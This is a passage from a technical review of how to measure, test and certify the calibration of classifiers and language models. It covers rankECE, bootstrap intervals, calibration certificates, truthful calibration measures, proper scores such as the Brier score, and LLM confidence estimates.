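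Their plot for a ResNet18 on about 1.28 million ImageNet training images shows that the model is well calibrated on the third of images with scores of at least 0.97. They also analyse single classes, such as 1,300 photographs of night snakes, for which the binned ECE varies enormously with the number of bins, while the Kuiper statistic is 6.78σ, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This is weak evidence of miscalibration because the images were selected by their true label. Suppose a calibrated model answers "night snake" with a score of 0.6 on a set of photographs, and 60% of them do show night snakes. On the night snakes alone, the model is right every time, so it looks badly underconfident.

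### Newer tests

The rankECE test from *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* also starts by sorting the cases by score. It multiplies each difference y − s by that of the next case, adds up the products and divides by n. As in kernel calibration error, such products average zero for a calibrated model and tend to be positive where neighbouring scores are off in the same direction. The test rejects at the 5% level if

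√n · rankECE / √(average of s²(1 − s)²) > 1.645.

This threshold is accurate for large samples. A second version guarantees the false-alarm rate for any sample size but is more conservative. With 1,000 uniform scores, the first version flags miscalibration at values above 0.0095 and the second at values above 0.025. In simulations, the first had about as much power as the best kernel tests and ran orders of magnitude faster.

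Because rankECE uses only neighbouring pairs, it is sensitive to fast oscillations but noisy for simpler errors. For a calibrated model with 1,000 uniform scores, its standard deviation is 0.0058, about the same as for a debiased estimate with 333 bins of three cases each. The debiased estimate with 15 bins would have a standard deviation of 0.0010. A model would have to be off by about 0.10 at every score for rankECE to detect it half the time, compared with about 0.04 for the 15-bin test.

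Other recent tests use more than a model's scores. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) uses boosted trees, trained on the inputs, to detect miscalibration. If the trees miss it, the false-alarm rate remains under control but the test may have little power. Jürgens and colleagues test an ensemble, a set of models used together. Their null hypothesis is that some weighted average of the models' predictions is calibrated, where the weights may vary by input. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) treats any calibration measure as a potential test and compares measures by how quickly their power to distinguish models grows with sample size.

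### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near zero

Papers often put an error bar on the ECE with the percentile bootstrap, which *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes for calibration metrics in general. The tester draws n cases from the test set with replacement, keeping each score with its real label, and recomputes the metric. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval. If the metric uses a calibration curve fitted to the test set, the tester must refit the curve for each resample.

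Unlike consistency resampling, which draws new labels from the scores, the bootstrap treats the observed gaps as real and adds fresh noise to them. For the 200 cases, a normal approximation puts the average bootstrapped ECE at 0.092, above the original ECE of 0.074, which is already inflated. The 90% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.14, which seems to rule out calibration even though consistency resampling gave a p-value of 0.08.

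Using a debiased estimate doesn't solve the problem, because bootstrapping brings back the noise that the debiasing removed. The estimate avoids that noise by never multiplying a case's difference by itself. But a bootstrap sample usually contains several copies of the same case, and multiplying the differences of two copies has the same effect as multiplying the original difference by itself.

Sun and colleagues constructed an interval for the L2 error that avoids resampling. The difficulty is that the debiased squared estimate behaves differently at zero. A simple analogy is an average X with true mean θ and variance 1/n. The error of X² as an estimate of θ² is roughly proportional to 1/√n when θ isn't zero, but to 1/n when it is. A single formula for the standard error therefore can't cover both cases. Their method has four steps:

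1. Compute the debiased squared error, and replace it with zero if it is negative.
2. Build an interval around it with the standard error for a miscalibrated model, adjusted so that it contains no negative values.
3. Add zero to the interval if the estimate is small enough to be plausible for a calibrated model.
4. Take square roots to get an interval for the L2 error.

In simulations with 100 cases, these 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. Two other general methods were reliable but gave wider intervals. The guarantee for the new intervals holds for large samples and assumes a smooth calibration function and scores that cover the whole possible range. Sun and colleagues leave the L1 error, which most papers report, to future work.

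The choice of interval changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data. The estimated L2 error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval was 2.97% to 11.30%, which excludes zero and is centred well above the estimate. The new interval was 0 to 8.27%. Sun and colleagues took this to suggest that the model is calibrated, but the interval is also compatible with an error of 8%.

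### Comparing two models on the same test set

Two models may have about the same calibration error even if one passes a calibration test and the other fails, so the tester needs to examine the difference directly. Sun and colleagues compare a separate interval for each model. For a DenseNet40 on CIFAR-100, the 90% interval for the L2 error was 4.26% to 5.99% after temperature scaling and 6.80% to 8.43% after training with focal loss, an alternative to log loss. Because these intervals don't overlap, Sun and colleagues call the difference significant. For a ResNet110, the intervals were 4.92% to 6.64% and 5.27% to 6.97%, which overlap, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally calibrated.

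Separate confidence intervals for two models' calibration errors don't account for both models having answered the same questions. Much of the noise comes from the labels, which the models share, so it can cancel in the difference between the errors. When one set of scores is a one-to-one recalibration of the other, the difference in squared calibration error equals the difference in Brier score, which is an average over cases and has an ordinary standard error.

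Changing the earlier three-score model's scores from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.25, 0.6 and 0.8 reduced its squared calibration error by 0.00975. If both versions are tested on the same 1,000 cases and their losses are subtracted case by case, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0017, so the improvement is clear. If each version is tested on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.011, which is larger than the improvement.

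Two different networks usually differ in refinement, so comparing their Brier scores doesn't isolate calibration. A tester can resample the cases, keeping both networks' scores for each case paired, and recompute the difference in debiased squared calibration error each time. Because duplicated cases bring back noise, the resamples should be used only to estimate the standard error, and the interval should be centred on the original difference. This is reasonable when both calibration errors are well above zero, but if either network is close to calibrated, the standard error can be unreliable for the same reason as for a single model.

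## How much data does it take to certify that calibration error is small?

A certificate gives an upper bound on a model's true calibration error, which passing a calibration test does not. The bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability comes from the random choice of test cases, so over many test sets the bound would be too low at most 5% of the time.

A model can fail a calibration test even when the data certify that its calibration error is small. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) predicted low birth weight from US birth records and checked the predictions on 1,000,000 births. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected calibration for one of their models with a p-value of essentially zero, but they could still conclude with 95% confidence that a prediction of 5% from that model meant a true probability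 between 4.6% and 6.7%.

Sun and colleagues' intervals also have an upper end, but their guarantee holds only for large samples, whereas the certificates below hold for any sample size. Each certificate needs an assumption about η or a change to the model, because no finite test set can bound the calibration error of an arbitrary model from above. Held-out recalibration needs neither, but it gives only a lower bound.

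### A fitted curve plus an allowance for its errors

Ciosek and colleagues start from the triangle inequality. For any substitute curve η̂,

E|S − η(S)| ≤ E|S − η̂(S)| + E|η̂(S) − η(S)|.

The tester can measure the first term on the right and has to bound the second by theory:

1. Fit η̂ on one part of the data.
2. On the other part, average the distance |s − η̂(s)| between the scores and the curve.
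3. Add an allowance for the chance that this average is too low. With m cases, a variance of v and a failure probability of δ, the allowance is √(2v ln(3/δ)/m) + 3 ln(3/δ)/m.
4. Add a bound on the average distance between η̂ and the true η.

Suppose the average in step 2 is 0.015 over 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For δ = 0.0125, the allowance in step 3 is about 0.002. If theory guarantees that the curve is within 0.03 of η on average, the certificate is 0.015 + 0.002 + 0.03 = 0.047. Most of this comes from step 4. Noise in the curve raises the certificate both through step 4 and by inflating the average in step 2.

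### Assuming bounded total variation

The first way to carry out step 4 is to assume that the total variation of η is at most V, with V = 1 for an η that never decreases. Ciosek and colleagues then sort the n fitting cases by score and choose the curve's values v₁, …, v_n to minimise

(1/2n) Σ (y_i − v_i)² + λ Σ |v_{i+1} − v_i|.

The first sum keeps the curve close to the labels, and the second penalises every rise and fall. The solution is a step function, so the method amounts to binning with boundaries chosen by the data. With a suitable λ, the curve's average error at the fitting cases is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most about

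2√V · (ln(4n/δ) / (8n))^(1/4).

A smaller term extends the bound to new cases. The curve's possible error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of fitting cases, so halving it takes about 16 times as many. For V = 1 and 95% confidence, it adds about 0.086 to the certificate with a million fitting cases and 0.048 with ten million.

### Adding noise to the scores

The second route makes η smooth instead of assuming that it is. The model replaces each score s₀ with a random score s between 0 and 1, drawn with a density proportional to

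sech((s − s₀)/h), where sech(x) = 2/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

The noise density is a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on h. The new calibration function at s is a weighted average of the old one, with more weight on original scores near s. Its slope equals 1/h times the covariance, under those weights, between the old calibration function and a quantity that stays between −1 and 1. Their standard deviations are at most 1/2 and 1, so the slope is at most 1/(2h) in absolute value. Ciosek and colleagues also show that the second derivative is at most 3/(2h²). The same argument with normal noise gives a slope bound of order 1/h², which is worse for small h.

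When h = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), the two limits are 32 and 6,144. Among scores that are not close to 0 or 1, half move by less than 0.014 and about 5% move by more than 0.05.

The tester then fits a kernel curve to the noisy scores. If w_i is the weight on case i, the curve's expected error at s is at most

b₁ Σ w_i |s − s_i| + (b₂/2) Σ w_i (s − s_i)² + ½ √(Σ w_i²),

where b₁ and b₂ are the limits on the two derivatives. The first and last terms would be enough, because a limit on the slope already limits how much η can change between s and s_i.

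The published proof has a small gap. It bounds the curve's error averaged over all the labels the fitting cases could have had, but certification requires a bound on the error of the one curve the tester fitted. A standard concentration inequality closes the gap. When the scores are evenly spread, it adds roughly √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the bound, which is less than 0.001 for ten million cases.

The certificate covers only the model with noise added. The noise can hide miscalibration, as it would in world B, but it can also create it. Suppose a model gives every case a score of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The noise makes the reported scores vary, while the true frequency at each of them is still 0.99. With h = 2⁻⁶, the noisy model has a true calibration error of about 0.015. Networks often give many scores close to 1, so this could matter in practice.

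### What the experiments found

Ciosek and colleagues measured how much the noise harms a model's ability to rank cases. They used AUROC, the probability that a random case with label 1 gets a higher score than a random case with label 0. Noise with h = 2⁻⁶ barely reduced AUROC on film reviews, spam detection and photographs of animals and vehicles. However, each test set had only 500 cases, and they had trained the networks with a loss that took the noise into account. AUROC is also a poor measure of how noise affects small probabilities. A fraud detector that needs to distinguish 0.001 from 0.01 could not do so under noise of this size.

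They then compared the certificates with known true errors on four synthetic calibration functions. The certificate exceeds the true error by an amount that scales as a power of n, and the table gives the exponent.

| Method | Exponent in theory | Exponent observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel curve, bounded derivatives | −1/3 | −0.41 to −0.21 |
| Step function, bounded variation | −1/4 | −0.42 to −0.16 |
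| Bins, bounded slope | −1/3 | −0.57 to −0.35 |

The kernel curve gave the tightest bounds, both here and on four real text datasets, but it still took about 10 million cases to certify the error to within 0.01 to 0.02. The ordinary binned ECE, which has no guarantee, was very competitive on three of the four synthetic functions. On the fourth, its error was large and did not shrink with more data.

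A better estimator probably wouldn't change the cube-root rate. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, gives a lower bound on the error of any estimator when the scores concentrate near the model's accuracy. Apart from a constant and logarithmic factors, it is

(Lε/n)^(1/3),

where L limits how fast η(s) − s changes and ε is the share of wrong answers. With the constant set to 1, L = 1 and 15% wrong answers, this is 0.022 for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Nobody has established that constant, so the figure indicates only a rough scale.

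At this rate, the number of cases needed is proportional to L, which Wang estimated to be between 1.4 and 2.5 for three language models on MMLU. The noise guarantees only that the slope is at most 32, so guaranteeing smoothness instead of estimating it can take more than ten times as much data.

### Models with few distinct scores

A model with only a few scores needs neither noise nor an assumption about η. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency among m independent cases misses the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). Dividing a total failure probability of α equally among B scores gives

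ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2m)).

With ten scores, 1,000 cases per score and 95% confidence, ε is √(ln 400 / 2,000), or about 0.055. If the largest observed gap is 0.02, the true gap at every score is at most 0.075, and so is every Lp calibration error.

*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) applies this to models whose scores come from histogram binning. The observed gap is then zero, so the certificate is just ε. The paper proves that a tester can use the same cases to set the bin boundaries and estimate the frequencies, as long as the frequencies exclude the cases that mark the boundaries, because the remaining cases in a bin are still independent draws given the boundaries. With ten bins, about 2,900 cases guarantee an error below 0.1 at every score with 90% confidence. An earlier analysis by Gupta and colleagues, which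 used separate cases for the boundaries, needed about 17,500 for a weaker guarantee. Scaling-binning also produces few distinct scores, so a tester can certify its output by applying Hoeffding's inequality to new data.

### Confidence bands for a monotone calibration function

Monotonicity is a stronger condition than a total variation of at most 1, and Dimitriadis and colleagues use the extra information to construct a band that contains all of η with 95% probability.

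Suppose 10,000 cases all have different scores, and a block of 1,000 neighbouring cases has scores from 0.70 to 0.72. If η never decreases, each case in the block has label 1 with probability at least η(0.70). The number of 1s therefore tends to be at least as high as if every case had that probability, so an ordinary upper confidence limit for a proportion is also valid for η(0.70). If 690 of the labels are 1, the upper limit is about 0.78, and it also applies to η at every score below 0.70. By the same reasoning, the lower limit is about 0.59 for η at 0.72 and at every higher score.

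These limits are wide because the method uses every possible block, about 50 million here, and divides the 5% failure probability among all the limits. At each score, the band runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. Its width shrinks at the rate (log n / n)^(1/3) where η has a limited slope and faster where η is flat. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 cases. In their simulations with monotone functions, 95% bands covered the true values more than 99.8% of the time, so the bands are wider than they need to be.

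The table compares how much each method adds to the measured gap when scores are evenly spread and the confidence level is 95%. The noise column leaves out the small allowance in step 3 above. The band column gives a normal approximation of the distance from a calibrated model's diagonal to the edge of the band near 0.5.

| Cases | 10 scores | 50 scores | Noise, h = 2⁻⁶ | Monotone band | Total variation at most 1 |
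|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.073 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.086 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.048 |

With 100,000 or more cases, rounding scores to 50 values gives a tighter certificate than adding noise, even though it limits the gap at every score, not just the average gap. It also changes the scores less, by 0.005 on average compared with about 0.018. Ciosek and colleagues object that binning is likely to harm classification because training can't take it into account. This concern is serious with ten bins but much less so with 50. Noise is still the better choice for a system that has to be trained end to end on its own reported scores.

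### When is monotonicity credible?

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that η never decreases exactly when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The curve plots the share of label-1 cases that score above a threshold against the share of label-0 cases that do, as the threshold falls. Its slope at a threshold s is proportional to η(s)/(1 − η(s)).

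Roelofs and colleagues cite this equivalence and argue that an estimator may freely assume monotonicity, since researchers regard departures from it as artificial. But the equivalence only restates the assumption. Looking at the ROC curve doesn't settle the question either. Gneiting and Vogel note that ROC curves from real samples typically aren't concave. Sampling noise alone can make them non-concave.

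The confidence bands provide a proper test of monotonicity, which the tester can reject if the upper limit falls below the lower limit at some score. The test rejected monotonicity for one of the three birth-weight models, for predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%, although the model was a simple regression with standard risk factors. The test needs a lot of data. In one simulation, η fell by about 0.08 across the middle of the range, and the test detected the fall 16% of the time with 16,384 cases and 89% of the time with 32,768. Passing the test on a typical benchmark is therefore weak evidence of monotonicity.

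Monotonicity is most plausible for a network's own probabilities on data like its training data. It can fail when the test data mix different kinds of input. Suppose a network is right on 90% of cases with scores near 0.9 and on 990 of 1,000 ordinary cases with scores near 0.99. If it also gives 0.99 to 500 corrupted images and is right on half of them, its accuracy near 0.99 is 1,240 out of 1,500, or about 83%, which is lower than its accuracy near 0.9.

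It is also doubtful that η is non-decreasing when a language model states its confidence in words or numbers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small model that runs on users' devices and found an average stated confidence of 98.8% on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.471 (interval 0.456 to 0.485). If η is non-decreasing, the ROC curve is concave and never goes below the diagonal, so the AUROC is at least 0.5. The result is therefore evidence that the model's accuracy fell somewhere as its stated confidence rose.

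A tester can still use the bands if η might fall slightly as the score rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that widening the band by γ on each side keeps the guarantee as long as η is never more than γ lower at a higher score than at a lower one. For stated confidences, the Hoeffding bound is usually simpler, because models tend to use only a few different numbers and the bound doesn't require η to be monotone.

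## Can a model lower its measured error by reporting worse probabilities?

Yes, because on a finite test set, the usual calibration measures tend to give a lower error to a model that gives every input the same score than to a model that gives the exact true probabilities.

The standard example, from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), has true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 such cases, evenly spread over that range. One model gives each case its true probability. No two scores are equal, so without binning, the observed frequency at each score is a single label, 0 or 1, which differs from the score by at least 1/3. The measured error is the average of these gaps, about 0.48, and more data doesn't reduce it. A second model gives every case a score of 0.5. Its score is compared with the frequency across all 1,000 labels,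 so its measured error averages 0.012, or about 0.39/√n for n cases.

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The first is far more informative, but its measured error is about 40 times as large. A model that always gives 0.51 is miscalibrated, yet its average error is only 0.015.

The table shows how other measures treat the two calibrated models. The figures are averages over the random labels, by a normal approximation.

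| Measure, 1,000 cases | True probabilities | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | 0.48 | 0.012 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.012 |

With 15 bins, the true probabilities occupy five bins of 200 cases each, and the noise from these bins adds up. The effect is much weaker for smooth calibration error, because its weights can't fit individual labels. With that measure, the true probabilities give an error at most about 22% higher than the constant prediction does.

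*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) named this problem. A measure is truthful if its average value over the random labels is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. It is approximately truthful if reporting the true probabilities always gives an average value within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Smooth calibration error is approximately truthful when the model gives all its scores before any labels are revealed, as on an ordinary test set.

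Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that replacing all the scores in any test set with their mean never raises the ECE, the binned ECE, the smooth calibration error or the lower distance to calibration. After the replacement, each of these equals the gap between the mean score and the overall frequency, and each was at least that large before.

The trick lowers measured error on real networks. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tried it on a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet images with 85% accuracy. For every image, they replaced the model's highest score with its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images and split the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

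| Version, 40,000 test images | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Accuracy was the same in all three versions, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would rank the constant first. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on combining two kinds of uncertainty, calls the same modification "absurd".

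A constant score equal to the model's accuracy is calibrated, so its low ECE is correct and would remain low with unlimited data. Truthfulness concerns the extra penalty that sampling noise puts on informative scores. Because of this penalty, a developer who chooses among models by their ECE may favour coarse scores without intending to.

### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline, Hu and Wu designed a measure without this penalty. It splits the scores into two bins at a boundary q, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With n cases, the averaged two-bin error is the average over q of

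[(1/n) Σ_{s_i < q} (s_i − y_i)]² + [(1/n) Σ_{s_i ≥ q} (s_i − y_i)]².

Take four cases with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and labels of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The differences, score minus label, are 0.2, −0.6, 0.7 and −0.1. The two sums change only when q passes a score, so there are five intervals to consider:

| Boundary q | Width | Sum below q | Sum above q | Squares added | Width × squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
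| 0–0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.4–0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.156 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The last column adds up to 0.196, and dividing by n² = 16 gives an averaged two-bin error of about 0.012. If the four scores were the true probabilities, this error would average 0.044 over random labels, so these labels give no sign of miscalibration.

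The measure is truthful because variances of independent labels add up. Let p_i be the true probability for case i. For any group B of cases,

E[(Σ_B (s_i − y_i))²] = (Σ_B (s_i − p_i))² + Σ_B p_i(1 − p_i).

Adding this over all groups gives a total noise of Σ p_i(1 − p_i), regardless of how the scores group the cases. A model's scores can therefore change only the first term, which is zero when s_i = p_i.

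The usual squared binned error is not truthful because it divides each bin's squared sum by the number of cases in the bin. A model can therefore lower the noise by putting its scores into fewer, larger bins. Hartline, Hu and Wu point out that equal-mass bins prevent this, since every bin has the same size whatever the scores are. The squared error with a fixed number of equal-mass bins is thus truthful, as long as the tester breaks ties at random. It would not be truthful with absolute values instead of squares, because for a single case with a true probability of 0.3, the average of |s − y| is lowest at s = 0, not at s = 0.3.

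A truthful measure can give a higher error as scores move closer to the true probabilities. Suppose half of all cases certainly have label 0 and half certainly have label 1. Scoring every case 0.5 gives an averaged two-bin error of 0, and so do perfect scores of 0 and 1. Scores of 0.25 and 0.75 are halfway between 0.5 and the perfect scores, but they are miscalibrated, so their error is correctly higher, at 0.016.

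This example also shows that the true probabilities can tie with a constant when the cases are fixed. If the tester draws the cases at random, only the true probabilities give the lowest average value, but their advantage can be tiny. For any calibrated model, the average value is exactly the Brier score divided by n. With 1,000 random cases from the range 1/3 to 2/3, the average is 0.000241 for the true probabilities and 0.000250 for a constant 0.5. The constant's value has a standard deviation of about 0.00035, so one test set would provide almost no evidence about which model is better.

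The debiased squared error described earlier is also nearly truthful. With bins fixed in advance and cases drawn at random, it averages zero for every calibrated model and zero or more for any other, so noise doesn't penalise the true probabilities. But when the cases are fixed, a wrong report can score lower than the true probabilities. If two cases in one bin have true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, predicting 0.5 for both makes the product of their differences between prediction and outcome average −0.0625, while the true probabilities average 0.

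### How it relates to smooth calibration error

The averaged two-bin error is on a squared scale. A model that always gives 0.5 when the true frequency is 0.6 has a value of 0.01 with unlimited data. In general,

(2/9) · (smooth calibration error)² ≤ averaged two-bin error ≤ 6 · smooth calibration error.

A version that uses absolute values instead of squares tracks the smooth calibration error more closely, always between 2/3 and 6 times that error, but it isn't truthful.

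Two bins are enough, even though wide bins let opposite gaps cancel, because of the averaging over boundaries. Any weight function with slope at most 1 is a combination of step functions that each jump from −1 to +1 at some boundary. The slope limit keeps the weight function from putting much weight on any narrow range of boundaries, so an average over evenly spread boundaries captures most of what the function could detect.

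Estimating the population value to within ε takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as for smooth calibration error. Computing the measure exactly on n cases takes time proportional to n log n, nearly all of it for sorting. Rounding the scores first reduces this to time proportional to n but adds an error of about 1/√n. The best algorithms that Hartline, Hu and Wu cite take time proportional to n log² n for smooth calibration error and n² log n for the lower distance.

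The measure can also be used to test whether a model is calibrated. A calibrated model gets a value of at most 1/n on at least three-quarters of test sets, while a model whose lower distance to calibration exceeds some constant times 1/√n gets more than 2/n on at least three-quarters of them. No test can detect distances that shrink faster than 1/√n.

### Several classes and top-label confidence

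Lu and colleagues extend the variance argument to more than two classes. For full-vector calibration, they add up the differences between score vectors and labels in each bin, take the squared length of the sum, and divide the total by n². For class-by-class calibration, they compute the squared error for each class and average the results. Both measures are truthful with any binning rule that doesn't use the labels.

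Top-label calibration is harder because the model's scores determine which class the tester checks. Suppose there are ten classes, and on every input the true probabilities are 0.5 for class A, 0.4 for class B and 0.1 for class C. A truthful model answers A with a score of 0.5 and is right half the time, so the binary measure averages 0.5 × 0.5 / n = 0.25/n. Another model gives all ten classes 0.1, and the rule for breaking ties selects C. This model is right 10% of the time, which matches its score. Its measured error averages 0.1 × 0.9 / n = 0.09/n, nearly two-thirds lower, because the outcome of its worse answer is more predictable.

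The correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by n, to the measured error. If the chosen answer has true probability q and a score equal to q, the total averages (1 − q²)/n, which falls as q rises. In the example, the truthful model averages 0.75/n and the other averages 0.99/n. The added term is at most 1/n, so it approaches zero as the test set grows.

For one small architecture in the CIFAR-100 experiments described earlier, Lu and colleagues report these rank correlations between calibration error and the share of wrong answers:

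| Measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual L1 error, top label | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Corrected squared error, top label | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful squared error, class by class | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

They take this as evidence that truthful measures rank models more reliably. The class-by-class measure is stable, but the corrected top-label measure still changes a lot between 2,000 bins and 5. High correlation with accuracy is an odd goal for a calibration measure. For a calibrated model, each truthful measure in the table averages a proper score divided by n, up to a constant factor, so it should correlate with accuracy when models are nearly calibrated. The stability comes largely from a noise term that is smaller for more informative models, rather than from a better estimate of miscalibration.

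Within those limits, the preference is sensible. Lu and colleagues prove that if one calibrated model's scores contain all the information in another's, a truthful measure never gives the first a higher average error. They warn that the ranking can fail for models far from calibrated, such as language models after instruction tuning.

### Forecasts made one after another

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast has more ways to lower the measured error. Suppose the first 100 outcomes are fair coin tosses, the next 100 are certainly 0 and the last 100 are certainly 1. An honest forecaster gives 0.5, then 0, then 1. If 54 of the tosses come up 1, the honest forecaster's ECE is 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013. A strategic forecaster also gives 0.5 to eight of the outcomes that are certainly 0. Then 54 of the 108 outcomes given 0.5 are 1, and the ECE is zero.

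Haghtalab and colleagues show that smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration fail in the same way here, although smooth calibration error is approximately truthful on an ordinary test set. Their alternative keeps each round with probability 1/2, computes the smooth calibration error of the kept rounds, and averages over all selections. The forecaster can't tell which past imbalances will count, so it gains little by correcting them. The error of honest forecasts is then within a constant factor of the best strategy's error.

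In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) consider measures whose average approaches zero for every calibrated model and stays above zero for every miscalibrated one. They prove that no such measure is exactly truthful at every sequence length, even when the outcomes are independent.

The simplest version of the proof assumes that the measure ignores the order of the rounds. Take n fair coin tosses followed by n outcomes that are certainly 1. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every toss gives 0. An honest forecaster then has n zeros at a score of 0.5 and n ones at a score of 1, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps reporting 0.5 after the tosses has n zeros and n ones at that score, which looks perfectly calibrated. If n is large enough, a measure that detects miscalibration must assign the second record a lower error. A forecaster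 can therefore lower their average error by reporting 0.5 for the certain outcomes in this case and being honest in every other. Gokul and colleagues remove the assumption about order by replacing calibrated rounds with miscalibrated ones, one at a time, until they find a round where dishonest reporting lowers the error.

The unavoidable gain can be exponentially small because such histories are so rare. To get close to that limit, Gokul and colleagues subtract a noise threshold from the smooth calibration error, replace negative results with zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. With a million rounds, the threshold and the multiple can both be 0.032. Smooth calibration errors below 0.032 then add nothing to the measure, and only the Brier score gives the forecaster an incentive to report honestly. None of this affects a neural network that answers a fixed test set without feedback.

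### Why not report the Brier score?

The Brier score and log loss are truthful by definition, and they are much older and simpler than the measures above. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Luciana Ferrer and Daniel Ramos argue that proper scores like these should replace calibration metrics whenever someone judges or compares finished models. If one model has lower calibration error and another has higher accuracy, those two figures don't determine which has better probabilities. A proper score ranks them, and it can be based on the losses from decisions that people would make using the probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos would use calibration metrics only during development, to decide whether a model needs recalibration. They see no practical role for reporting the calibration of a model that nobody can change.

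The vision transformer supports them, since both proper scores exposed the constant immediately. The weakness of proper scores is that they don't approach zero for a calibrated model. The best possible forecast of a fair coin has a Brier score of 0.25 however many tosses there are. A change in the score can therefore come entirely from how well the model separates cases. Here are two models, each of which gives its two scores equally often:

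| | Scores | True frequencies | L1 calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Newer model | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.545 |

Both proper scores are better for the newer model, although it is overconfident and the older one is perfectly calibrated. Someone who took the lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration would pick the wrong model. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) also argues that combining calibration and refinement in one score can hide which of them improved. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that clinical researchers often misunderstand the score.

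Most users should still prefer the newer model, especially if they can recalibrate it, which would lower its Brier score to 0.16. But a user who treats its scores as true probabilities may do worse with it. Suppose acting gains 0.15 if the outcome happens and loses 0.85 if it doesn't, so acting is worthwhile only when the probability is above 0.85. This user would act on the newer model's score of 0.9 and lose 0.05 per case on average. With the older model, they would never act, so they would lose nothing. Ferrer and Ramos could reply that a scoring rule based on this user's gains and losses is also proper and would rank the models correctly. That works when the tester knows those gains and losses, but the publisher of a general-purpose model usually doesn't.

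Another practical problem with log loss is that it becomes infinite if a method assigns zero probability to the correct class of even one image among 40,000. This happened with both histogram binning and isotonic regression in the vision transformer experiment.

Reporting both a calibration error and a proper score avoids most of these mistakes. Chidambaram and Ge recommend choosing a calibration error that is a component of the proper score, such as the squared calibration error with the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows the benefit with an example in which boosted trees separated cases slightly less well than logistic regression but were much better calibrated. Splitting the log loss put both differences on the same scale and favoured the trees. The split still requires an estimate of η.

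## What do published calibration figures for large language models show?

Large language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but nearly all of them were underconfident on the two easiest sets. The reported calibration error also depends on how the tester gets a confidence score from the model.

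### Where the scores come from

**Token probabilities.** For a multiple-choice answer, testers need the probability of only one token. For a written answer, they often average the log-probabilities of its tokens and exponentiate the result. They can also ask the model whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". These methods give nearly every answer a different score, so all the difficulties described in the earlier sections apply.

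**Agreement among samples.** The tester asks the same question, say, 16 times and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the score. This score has only 16 possible values, so it is easy to estimate how often the answer is right at each one. But the share is noisy. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 75% of the time on every question, and that answer is right on 75% of the questions. With unlimited samples, every score would be 0.75 and the model would be calibrated. With 16 samples, the scores scatter around 0.75 and the true calibration error is about 0.09. With 100, it is about 0.035. The score is therefore undefined unless the report gives the number of samples.

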